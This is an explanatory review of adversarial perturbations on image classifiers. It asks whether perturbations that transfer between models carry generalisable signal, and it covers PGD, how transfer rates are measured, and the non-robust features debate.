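# Do adversarial perturbations that transfer between models carry less generalisable signal?

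## What are transfer and generalisable signal?

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on labelled examples and judge it on test images it has not seen. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied accurate classifiers and reported that, for every network and every image they tried, they found a change too small for a person to notice that made the network give a wrong label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation.

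They also found that a perturbation computed on one network often fooled another, even when the second had a different number of layers or had been trained on different images. This effect is called transfer. An attacker computes the perturbation on the source model, then tries it on a separately trained target model.

Researchers found in 2019 that a new model can also learn the real task from some perturbations. They test for this by training the model on perturbed images with the wrong labels, then scoring it on ordinary test images. A perturbation's generalisable signal is whatever in it makes that learning possible. It is hard to say whether transfer and signal go together, partly because the literature uses some of the terms in more than one sense.

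### How attackers compute a perturbation

Every attack works under a size limit, usually written ε. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. Both limits allow a tiny change everywhere, but ℓ2 also allows a larger change concentrated in a few pixels. For example, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 2.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

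Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the usual explanation of why such small perturbations are enough. Suppose a model scores an input x by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, giving the score w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a limit of ε = 8/255 allows a shift of about 96 times the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

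The standard method for deep networks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs the model's loss, the quantity that training makes small, which is high when the model thinks a given label unlikely. It goes like this:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the allowed distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.
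3. Take a small step of size α in that direction. Under the ℓ∞ limit the method keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by α.
4. If the image has left the allowed region, return it to the nearest allowed point, then go back to the second step.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

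where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the return to the allowed region. Nakkiran ran ten rounds with α = 2/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were similar, which is much of why PGD became the default attack. But the perturbations were far apart, often nearly at right angles to each other. So a source model has many adversarial examples with about the same loss near any one image, and they need not be alike in other respects.

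The attack described so far is untargeted. It raises the loss on the correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance, called the target class, and lowers the loss on that class. The attack succeeds only if the model predicts the target class. The target class is unrelated to the target model. Targeted attacks matter for studying signal because the new model trains with the target class as the label.

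### Universal does not mean transferable

A perturbation can be general because it works on many inputs or because it works on many models. Szegedy and colleagues called adversarial examples "somewhat universal", meaning that they work on many models. Three years later, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gave "universal" the meaning it has kept, which is that one perturbation works on many inputs. Their universal perturbation is a single vector v, within the size limit, that changes the model's label on most images drawn from the data. A standard perturbation is made for one particular image.

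Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that their notion of generality differs from the one in Szegedy's work, and they kept the phrase "doubly universal" for perturbations that generalise across both images and networks. One such perturbation, which they computed on the network VGG-19, changed the label on more than half of the images for each of five other networks.

Still, neither property implies the other. A standard perturbation might fool twenty models on the image it was made for and have no effect on the next image. A universal perturbation might fool its source model on nearly every image but fail on every other model. The two properties are easy to confuse because Goodfellow and colleagues used the same account to explain both. They argued that a perturbation works on other images because its direction matters more than the exact starting point, and that it works on other models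 because separately trained models learn similar weights. The first claim is about the shape of one model and the second is about how much two models resemble each other, so one could be true and the other false.

### Features, useful and otherwise

Most of the later debate uses definitions from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take the simplest case, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. E is the average over the population of data.

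A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

In words, the feature correlates with the correct label. It is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where inf picks, for each input, the allowed perturbation δ that hurts most. In words, the correlation survives even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. A **useful non-robust feature** passes the first test with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ from zero upwards. It helps on ordinary data, and an attacker can cancel or reverse it.

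Usefulness here is a property of the data, and neither formula refers to a model. A classifier in this framework returns the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether it is robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models rely on non-robust features and that attackers exploit this. Much of this subject depends on their next inference, which is that two models trained on samples of the same data will probably pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature for one model will reverse it for the other.

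The definitions have known flaws. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that blending a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust, even though its useful and fragile parts are unrelated. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Ilyas and colleagues accepted Goh's point but replied that their experiments rule out such blends, even though their formal definition does not. That seems right, and it is a reason to rely more on what a new model can learn from a perturbation than on whether some function meets the definition.

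### Four directions and two models

A small invented example shows how transfer and signal need not occur together. Each input has four coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one. In the population, coordinates 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, while coordinates 3 and 4 are pure noise. The attacker may change an input by at most 0.5.

Goh showed that a linear feature's robust usefulness equals its correlation with the label minus a penalty that grows with ε. For a single coordinate of variance one, the penalty is ε under either size limit. Coordinates 1 and 2 therefore have a robust usefulness of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which makes them useful non-robust features. Coordinates 3 and 4 are not useful even before the penalty.

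Model A has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and model B has weights (1, 0, 1, 0). Each predicts +1 when its score, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates, is positive. Suppose an input's correct label is +1 and its coordinates all equal 0.1. A's score is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so both are right. The attacker, who can see only A, then lowers one coordinate by 0.5.

| Coordinate lowered | Correlation with label | A's score | B's score | Transfers to B? | Carries signal? |
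|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | no | no |

All four pushes fool A by the same margin. The last column comes from a thought experiment in which every training input gets a random new label and a push of 0.5 towards that label in the same coordinate, and a third model is trained on the result. The coordinate now correlates with the new labels, so the third model gives it a positive weight. If the coordinate is 1 or 2, that weight also helps on unaltered data, because the coordinate predicts the true label there. Coordinates 3 and 4 are noise, so a model trained on either one will do no better than chance on unaltered data.

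The example also shows that universality is distinct from transfer. Each of the four pushes lowers A's score by 0.5 on every input, so all four are equally universal for A, but only two transfer to B.

A real attack, such as PGD on A under the ℓ∞ limit, would lower all four coordinates by 0.5 instead of picking one, and B's score would drop from 0.2 to −0.8. Coordinate 1, which carries signal, and coordinate 3, which does not, each account for half of that drop. Someone who saw only that B was fooled could not tell how much each had contributed.

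### Why would B use a useless coordinate?

The weight on coordinate 3 looks like the artificial part of the example, because it is unclear why two models would both rely on that coordinate if it is noise.

One reason is shared training data. In a finite sample, some noise correlates with the label by chance; with 100 examples, a correlation of about 0.1 is typical. If A and B are trained on the same sample, both are exposed to the same chance correlations. Nakkiran built a toy task to show that fitting such noise can make a network much less robust. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran also trained a network until it fitted 10,000 of these images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on nearly every test image.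 The toy task does not show whether a second network would overfit in the same directions, as coordinate 3 requires.

Accidental patterns in shared training images cannot fully explain transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves with no images in common, trained networks on each half, and found that perturbations still transferred between the two groups.

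The other reason is a shared bias in how models learn. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe one form it could take. A network often represents more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, and an attacker can exploit the interference. Models that arrange their features in the same way will have the same interference. In the paper's synthetic tasks, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of different models converged.

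There is evidence from larger models that transfer depends on what two models have in common. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked face images, varying the architecture, pretraining and training data, and tested perturbations from each detector on all the others. With one attack method, a shared architecture raised the transfer rate by about 22 percentage points and shared training data by only 3. With a second method, shared training data raised it by 19 points and shared pretraining by 21. These figures fit coordinates 3 and 1 equally well, since models with the same data and pretraining should also learn the same useful features.

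### The question

The definitions therefore don't determine whether perturbations that transfer carry more or less generalisable signal. They will tend to carry more if attacks on real models mostly exploit patterns that are useful and widely shared, like coordinate 1, or useless and peculiar to one model, like coordinate 4. They will tend to carry less if attacks mostly exploit useful patterns that few models pick up, like coordinate 2, and useless ones that many models share, like coordinate 3. We need experiments to find out which case is closer to the truth.

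The question is whether a new model can learn less about the real task from perturbations that more often fool independently trained target models. The comparison is among perturbations that obey the same size limit and all fool the same source model.

A yes would surprise many people in the field, because they treat transfer as evidence of shared useful features. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer that way, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) base a measuring tool on the idea in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and check whether a perturbation changes the copies' average output. If it does, they count the perturbation as using features of the data. If the output barely changes, they call the perturbation an "adversarial bug", a blind spot specific to one set of weights. They support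 this assumption with experiments, but allow that it may fail where training runs vary a lot. In the four-coordinate example, the tool could also fail if all the copies had learned the same useless coordinate 3, because it would count that coordinate as a feature of the data.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found less generalisable signal in universal perturbations than in standard ones, and the idea that transferable perturbations carry less signal probably comes partly from this finding. In that paper, "universal" means working on many images. The finding would be about transfer only if "universal" meant working across models, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Park and colleagues themselves used transfer as a proxy for shared non-robust features.

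## How is transfer between models measured?

Researchers report transfer as a percentage, but one batch of perturbed images can give very different percentages depending on which images they count and what they accept as success. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a source model and one or more target models.
2. Compute perturbations on the source model for a set of test images, under a fixed size limit.
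3. Decide which of the perturbed images to count.
4. Show those images to the target model without further changes, and report the share that fool it.

The target model is not used until the last step. If the attacker keeps adjusting the perturbation after seeing the target's answers, that is a different kind of attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, puts such attacks in a separate category.

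### Five transfer rates from one attack

Most of the disagreement comes from the third step, and invented counts show how much it can matter. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 test images in ten classes, 100 of each, and that source model A and target model B label all of them correctly. The attacker perturbs every image on A with "dog" as the target class. Both models still answer "dog" for the 100 dog photographs. The other 900 images come out like this:

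| | Images | B answers "dog" | B gives another wrong label | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A answers "dog" | 800 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| A is still right | 100 | 5 | 15 | 80 |

At least five transfer rates follow from these counts:

| Success on B means | Images counted | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| any wrong label | all 1,000 | 420 / 1,000 = 42% |
| any wrong label | the 800 that fooled A | 400 / 800 = 50% |
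| "dog" | all 1,000 | 265 / 1,000 = 26.5% |
| "dog" | the 900 not already labelled "dog" | 165 / 900 = 18.3% |
| "dog" | the 800 that fooled A | 160 / 800 = 20% |

Excluding failures on the source raises the first rate from 42% to 50%. Requiring the target class lowers it, because the 240 images that the two models misclassified as different classes no longer count. The third rate is misleading because 100 of its 265 successes are dog photographs that would have counted without any attack.

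Published studies use several of these conventions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counts every perturbed image, including those that failed to fool the source model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) counts only images that fooled the source, and calls the result the "fooling rate". *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the same term for a share of all perturbed images, and *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on radar images, uses it for a share of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Fooling rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the definitions.

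### Ordinary mistakes

The invented example left out the mistakes that models make on unaltered images, which can outnumber the mistakes caused by transfer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported their results under two conventions. They perturbed 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using an iterative attack aimed at the class that the source model rated least likely. A second model of the same design mislabelled 32% of all the perturbed images. When they counted only images that the source model had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the rate fell to 13%.

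The gap probably arises because models of this design mislabel about 22% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. If the second model got that 22% wrong, plus 13% of the remaining 78%, its total error would be about 32%. If so, about two thirds of the higher figure is unrelated to transfer. Failures on the source model can't explain the gap, because the attack fooled that model almost every time.

Mamede and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of deepfake detectors by scoring each target model only on images it had classified correctly before the attack. Suya and colleagues point out that this also settles whether an "error" means a departure from the true label or from the model's earlier answer, because the two are the same when the earlier answer was right.

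Comparing perturbations that all fool the same source requires both filters, which keep only images that the target classified correctly before the attack and the source misclassified after it. The second filter can bias comparisons between attacks, because a weak attack fools the source only on the easier images, which may also be easier to fool the target with. Its filtered transfer rate is then measured on an easier set of images than a strong attack's. A fair comparison of two attacks would use only the images on which both fool the source.

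### What "independently trained" can mean

Kurakin and colleagues used four models. A and B were both Inception v3 and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. C differed from them in these ways and also in its activation function, the non-linear function each unit applies to its input. D was the larger Inception v4. With a one-step attack, perturbations made on A fooled B 56% of the time, C 58% and D 47%. With a 20-step attack, the rates were 46%, 45% and 33%. Changing the activation function made almost no further difference, but changing the architecture lowered the rate by about ten percentage points.

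What a transfer test shows depends on how the models differ. If a perturbation fails on a model that differs only in its seed, it probably exploits one particular set of weights. Changing the architecture also changes which patterns are easy to learn. If the models were trained on separate data, transfer can't be due to chance correlations in a shared sample. Changing the training method changes what training rewards. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 architectures, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training (training on perturbed images). It tests eight sources against sixteen targets to separate the effect of architecture from that of training method.

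Models described as independent often have training data in common. The 60 deepfake detectors were trained on different kinds of faked faces but the same set of real ones, and many started from the same pretraining data. Mamede and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much transfer varies from one training run to the next.

Transfer rates can depend heavily on how much the models' architectures differ. Yu and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small local patches of the image. The perturbations that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled three other convolutional networks, at rates of 49% for DenseNet-121, 41% for VGG-16 and 12% for Inception v3. The rate was 2% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another from the start. Across the 18 target models and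 12 attack methods they tested, no perturbed image fooled every model. Most earlier papers had tested only convolutional networks, so their transfer rates probably overestimate transfer between models in general.

### The transfer matrix

When comparing several models, researchers arrange the rates in a transfer matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The diagonal holds each attack's success on its own source. Su and colleagues built the largest such matrix of its time, using 18 ImageNet models from seven architecture families, which gave 306 ordered pairs of different models. They used 1,000 random test photographs and left out those a model already got wrong. For untargeted attacks, they reported the share of perturbed images that the target model mislabelled. For targeted attacks, they counted a success if the intended class was among the target model's five most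 likely answers. Even by this generous standard, targeted attacks transferred far less.

Iterative perturbations transferred at close to 100% between DenseNets of different depths, among ResNets, and between the two VGG models. Transfer to other families was often much worse. The perturbation limit in these tests was ε = 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the paper's formulas suggest, that is nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255, so the near-perfect rates may not hold for smaller perturbations.

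The matrix was also asymmetric. Perturbations from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception v2, but the reverse was not true. The two VGG models were better sources than the rest under every attack method. Su and colleagues suggested that VGG perturbations transfer well because VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the other models were developed from that design.

The earlier four-coordinate example shows how such an asymmetry could arise. Model A relies on all four coordinates, and model B relies only on coordinates 1 and 3. Every push to one coordinate that fools B also fools A, but only half of those that fool A also fool B. A model that relies on a few widely used patterns is therefore a good source of transferable perturbations, whether or not those patterns are useful. This explanation fits the VGG result, although Su and colleagues did not test it. A transfer rate is also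 not simply a measure of how similar two models are, because it can depend on which model is the source, while similarity is the same in both directions. Hwang, Han and colleagues nevertheless built a similarity measure from transfer and applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022).

### Do stronger attacks transfer less?

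Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the attacks that worked best on the source model transferred worst. The figures below are for perturbations computed on the source model, A, and tested on another model, B, with ε = 16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | A's error, all images | B's error, all images | Transfer rate, source successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 65% | 52% | 56% |
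| 20 steps, untargeted | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| 20 steps, least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's weights, much as a model can overfit to its training images, but did not investigate further. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the last column. When all images are counted, the first two attacks transfer almost equally well. The third attack differs from the second in its goal as well as its strength, since it aims for a specific, unlikely class but any error counts as a success.

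Su and colleagues later found the same pattern. One-step attacks transferred best, and iterative attacks transferred better with fewer iterations. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports nearly the opposite. The iterative attack usually transferred better than the one-step attack, especially between similar architectures, and did worse mainly when transferring from VGG models to ResNets and DenseNets.

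Newer attacks have largely removed the trade-off. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced a method that adds a running total of earlier gradients to each new one, so that the perturbation follows directions that recur from step to step. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the plain iterative attack transferred less and less, while the momentum version kept a high rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, have since collected more than 100 attacks and tested them under common settings. These are some of their untargeted results, with ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 16/255:

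| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Plain iterative | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

MEF, the best of the methods that change only how the attack uses gradients, looks for perturbed images whose loss stays high even when the image moves slightly in any direction. It fools the source about as often as the plain iterative attack and fools VGG-16 more than twice as often. So the poor transfer comes from the plain iterative attack, not from strength on the source alone. Answering the question about signal requires sets of perturbations with the same source and size limit and nearly the same success on the source, but very different transfer rates. The last three rows come close to this.

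### The pairing and the attack both matter

The deepfake-detector study, from September 2026, has the clearest current evidence on how much the choice of models and attack matters. Mamede and colleagues built 60 detectors from six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, then perturbed 2,000 faked images against each detector so that it would classify them as real. This gave 3,540 ordered source-target pairs for each of two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack runs several standard attacks in turn. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works on average after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise.

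AutoAttack and CW-EOT had similar success rates on their source detectors, 99.78% and 99.96%, but their mean rates on other detectors were 7.21% and 19.52%. The random changes in CW-EOT may explain part of the difference. CW-EOT also pushes images past the detector's decision threshold by a set margin, and Su and colleagues found that requiring a larger margin improved transfer for another attack.

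Mamede and colleagues isolated each factor by comparing pairs of detectors that matched on the others. Sharing an architecture had a 22-point effect under AutoAttack and a 13-point effect under CW-EOT, while sharing pretraining had effects of 9 and 21 points respectively. The effect of each kind of similarity therefore depends on the attack, so no single measure of similarity between two models will suit every attack.

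They found no consistent asymmetry in transfer between broad groups of models, such as transformers and convolutional networks. This does not contradict Su and colleagues, because asymmetries in opposite directions between individual pairs can cancel out in a group average.

A target can also be vulnerable even when the average success rate is low. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any perturbation from a pool of sources fooled the target. They left out sources with the target's architecture and sources trained on all of the target's faked images. The mean success rate still reached 64.48% with both attacks in the pool. This is an upper bound, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to choose the right perturbation each time. But it shows that different sources fool a target on different images. This gives some support to the proposal in *Quantifying the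 Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) to test each target with at least one source that represents images in a similar way and at least one that does not.

### Other things that change the rate

Perturbation size is probably the most important confounder. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the size limit ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, because nearly all already did. The number that also fooled the target model rose by more than 20%. Two sets of perturbations can therefore look equally strong on the source but transfer at different rates because one is larger. Yu and colleagues found that even the ranking of attack methods can change with the size limit.

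There is no single right number of attack steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. Wang and colleagues use 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, so a comparison between the two kinds also includes a thirtyfold difference in steps. Suya and colleagues argue for giving attacks equal computing time, because a step takes much longer in some methods than in others.

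Image handling can weaken a perturbation before the target model receives it. Models often take inputs of different sizes, and Su and colleagues found that resizing a perturbed image could sharply reduce transfer, so they cropped the image or added a white border instead. Wang and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before scoring them, because some studies use fractional pixel values that these files cannot store.

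Crafting a perturbation on several source models at once usually raises its transfer rate. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the rate keeps rising as the attacker adds source models, and that it exceeded 90% on the commercial model GPT-4o. Using an ensemble also favours perturbations that exploit something its members share, so it changes what the perturbation contains as well as how strong it is. Because every model in the ensemble is a source, transfer has to be tested on a model outside it.

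Measured transfer also depends on the target's accuracy and fragility. In the table above, the one-step attack fooled VGG-16 more often than the model it was computed on. Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may also have attacked different models, because the widely used torchvision library has replaced its pretrained ResNet weights with more robust ones, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Scoring universal perturbations

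Researchers usually score a universal perturbation v by whether it changes the model's answer. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, give the two standard measures. For a model f and a target class t, they are

fooling rate = share of all images x with f(x + v) ≠ f(x)

targeted success rate = share of images outside class t with f(x + v) = t

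When measuring transfer, f is the target model and v comes from the source model. The first formula doesn't use the true label, so an image counts as fooled even if v changes a wrong prediction to the correct one.

The fooling rate also needs a baseline, because random noise changes some predictions. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), perturbations from ResNet-18 had fooling rates of 33% to 49% on other architectures, compared with 8% to 10% for a random perturbation.

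Universal perturbations can overfit to the images used to compute them, so they should be scored on new images. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) uses 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images to compute each perturbation and 10,000 test images to score it, with random perturbations as a control.

Comparing universal perturbations with standard ones, as Park and colleagues did, requires the same source and target models, test images, goal, definition of success and size limit for both. The usual size limits differ, however. Weng and colleagues used ε = 10 on the 0-to-255 scale for universal perturbations, while Wang and colleagues used 16 for standard ones.

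It is harder to equalise how often the perturbations fool the source model. In the invented example, standard perturbations turned 800 of the 900 non-dog images into "dog" on A, and 160 of those also became "dog" on B. Suppose a universal perturbation of the same size turns only 400 into "dog" on A and 100 of those on B, with no other successes on B. The universal perturbation transfers better when only the images that fooled A are counted (25% against 20%), but worse when all 900 are counted (11% against 18%). Shrinking the standard perturbations until they fool A equally often would make the sizes unequal. Scoring both kinds only on images where both fool A keeps size and source success equal, but the result then applies only to images on which a universal perturbation can fool A.

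## How is the generalisable signal in a perturbation measured?

The four-coordinate example relied on a thought experiment, in which a third model learned from inputs with random new labels and a push towards those labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran much the same experiment on real photographs. Their procedure, the relabelled-training test, has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the source model, on a correctly labelled training set.
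2. For each training image x with label y, choose a target class t.
3. Run targeted PGD on the source model to find the image within distance ε of x that has the lowest loss on t.
4. Put that perturbed image into a new training set with the label t.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the new set alone, in the ordinary way.
6. Measure the new model's accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

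The source model was a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps of size 0.1 under an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, each can change by about 0.009, or a little over two levels on the usual 0–255 scale. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the test with ε = 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

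To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. If a model trained on it can still classify ordinary photographs correctly, the perturbations must have contained useful signal. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), perturbations that added only meaningless patterns, like coordinates 3 and 4, would give the new model poor test accuracy.

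### Random labels and shifted labels

The two versions of the test differ only in how the target class t is chosen. In the random version, t is drawn uniformly from all the classes, so what a person sees in the image gives no information about its new label. In the fixed-shift version, t is always the class after the image's original class in the list, so every dog photograph is labelled "frog", every frog photograph is labelled "horse", and so on.

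| The new model's training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A model that learned nothing from the random version would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The actual score was 63.3%, so PGD perturbations must exploit more than meaningless quirks of the source model. The score doesn't show what kind of useful pattern they contain.

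The fixed-shift version is a harder test. The visible content now predicts the new label perfectly, but a model that relied on it would learn to label dogs as frogs and would get nearly every test image wrong. The new model can score well only by relying more on the perturbations than on the visible content, so a good score can't come from robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues checked which rule the new model had learned by scoring it again on test images whose labels they had also shifted by one class. The model gave the correct class for 43.7% of the images and the shifted class for 16.2%. In case years of reuse had made the standard test set too easy, they also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs. The scores on that set were 55% for random labels and 44% for shifted ones.

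The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because the nine classes differ greatly in size. The dog class combines 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. If the test images keep those proportions, a model that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. Relabelled training doesn't bias a model towards that prediction, so the results are still evidence of learning. But the gap between 64.4% and 43.7% doesn't show that perturbations on Restricted ImageNet carry more signal.

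### Robust feature leakage

The random version has a known weakness. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly, and a new model may be able to learn from that shift.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust because 0.1 is too little to turn +1 into −1. Random relabelling reduces its correlation with the label to zero. The attacker then pushes every image by 0.1 towards its new label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. If nothing else in the data predicts the label, a new model will use this feature, which classifies unaltered cats and dogs perfectly.

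Shifting the labels prevents this. With only two classes, the shift swaps the labels "cat" and "dog", so the correlation starts at −1. The push raises it only to −0.9, so a model that used the feature would learn the wrong rule.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a linear model to be robust and took its ten class scores as features. Because these features are linear, their robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25 can be proved. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these scores as input. The classifier scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set after training on random labels, and 6.81% after training on shifted labels.

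Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% matches the published score for Restricted ImageNet. The published CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, the ten robust features could account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, as Goh noted, because a deep network could extract robust features that a linear model can't.

Ilyas and colleagues got a similar figure in a control experiment, which repeated the test with an adversarially trained source model. Small perturbations seldom change such a model's predictions, so the perturbations made with it should contain few strong non-robust patterns. The new model still scored 25.2% with random labels, although its accuracy had been falling as training went on. With shifted labels it scored 5.8% and gave the shifted class for 65.5% of the test images, so it had mostly learned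 from the visible content.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage was a valid concern and said it was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-shift version. Goh found no leakage in that version and agreed that its result was more reliable. The random score is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the non-robust signal, and the fixed-shift score as evidence that such signal exists.

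*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features people could recognise, and that a new model learns from these despite the seemingly wrong labels. This contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' view that the useful patterns are incomprehensible to people. It is still consistent with the test scores, which depend on whether a pattern helps a new model, regardless of whether people could recognise it.

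### Is the new model only copying the source?

Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the test is a case of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour. The source model determines which perturbation goes with which label, so information about the source could reach the new model through the training set.

To show that perturbations are not needed for this, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

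In another of Wallace's experiments, a model trained on MNIST digits assigned a digit to each image in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new model trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels scored 91% on real digits.

In the reply, Engstrom and colleagues distinguished between copying weights and copying features. Their test also works when the new model has a different architecture from the source, so the new model can't be recovering the source's weights. It must instead be learning to use the same features, as they had claimed. If those features were useless on real images, a model that copied them would be useless on them too.

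They explained Wallace's results in the same way. A half-trained model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a "frog". A new model trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true.

They also argued that matching a deep network's outputs on a set of training points isn't enough to reproduce the network. A linear classifier has so few parameters that a modest set of consistently labelled points can determine it, but a deep network can fit the same points in many different ways. They cited an earlier failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise, and Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations, which fool the source model just as reliably but from which a new model learns almost nothing useful.

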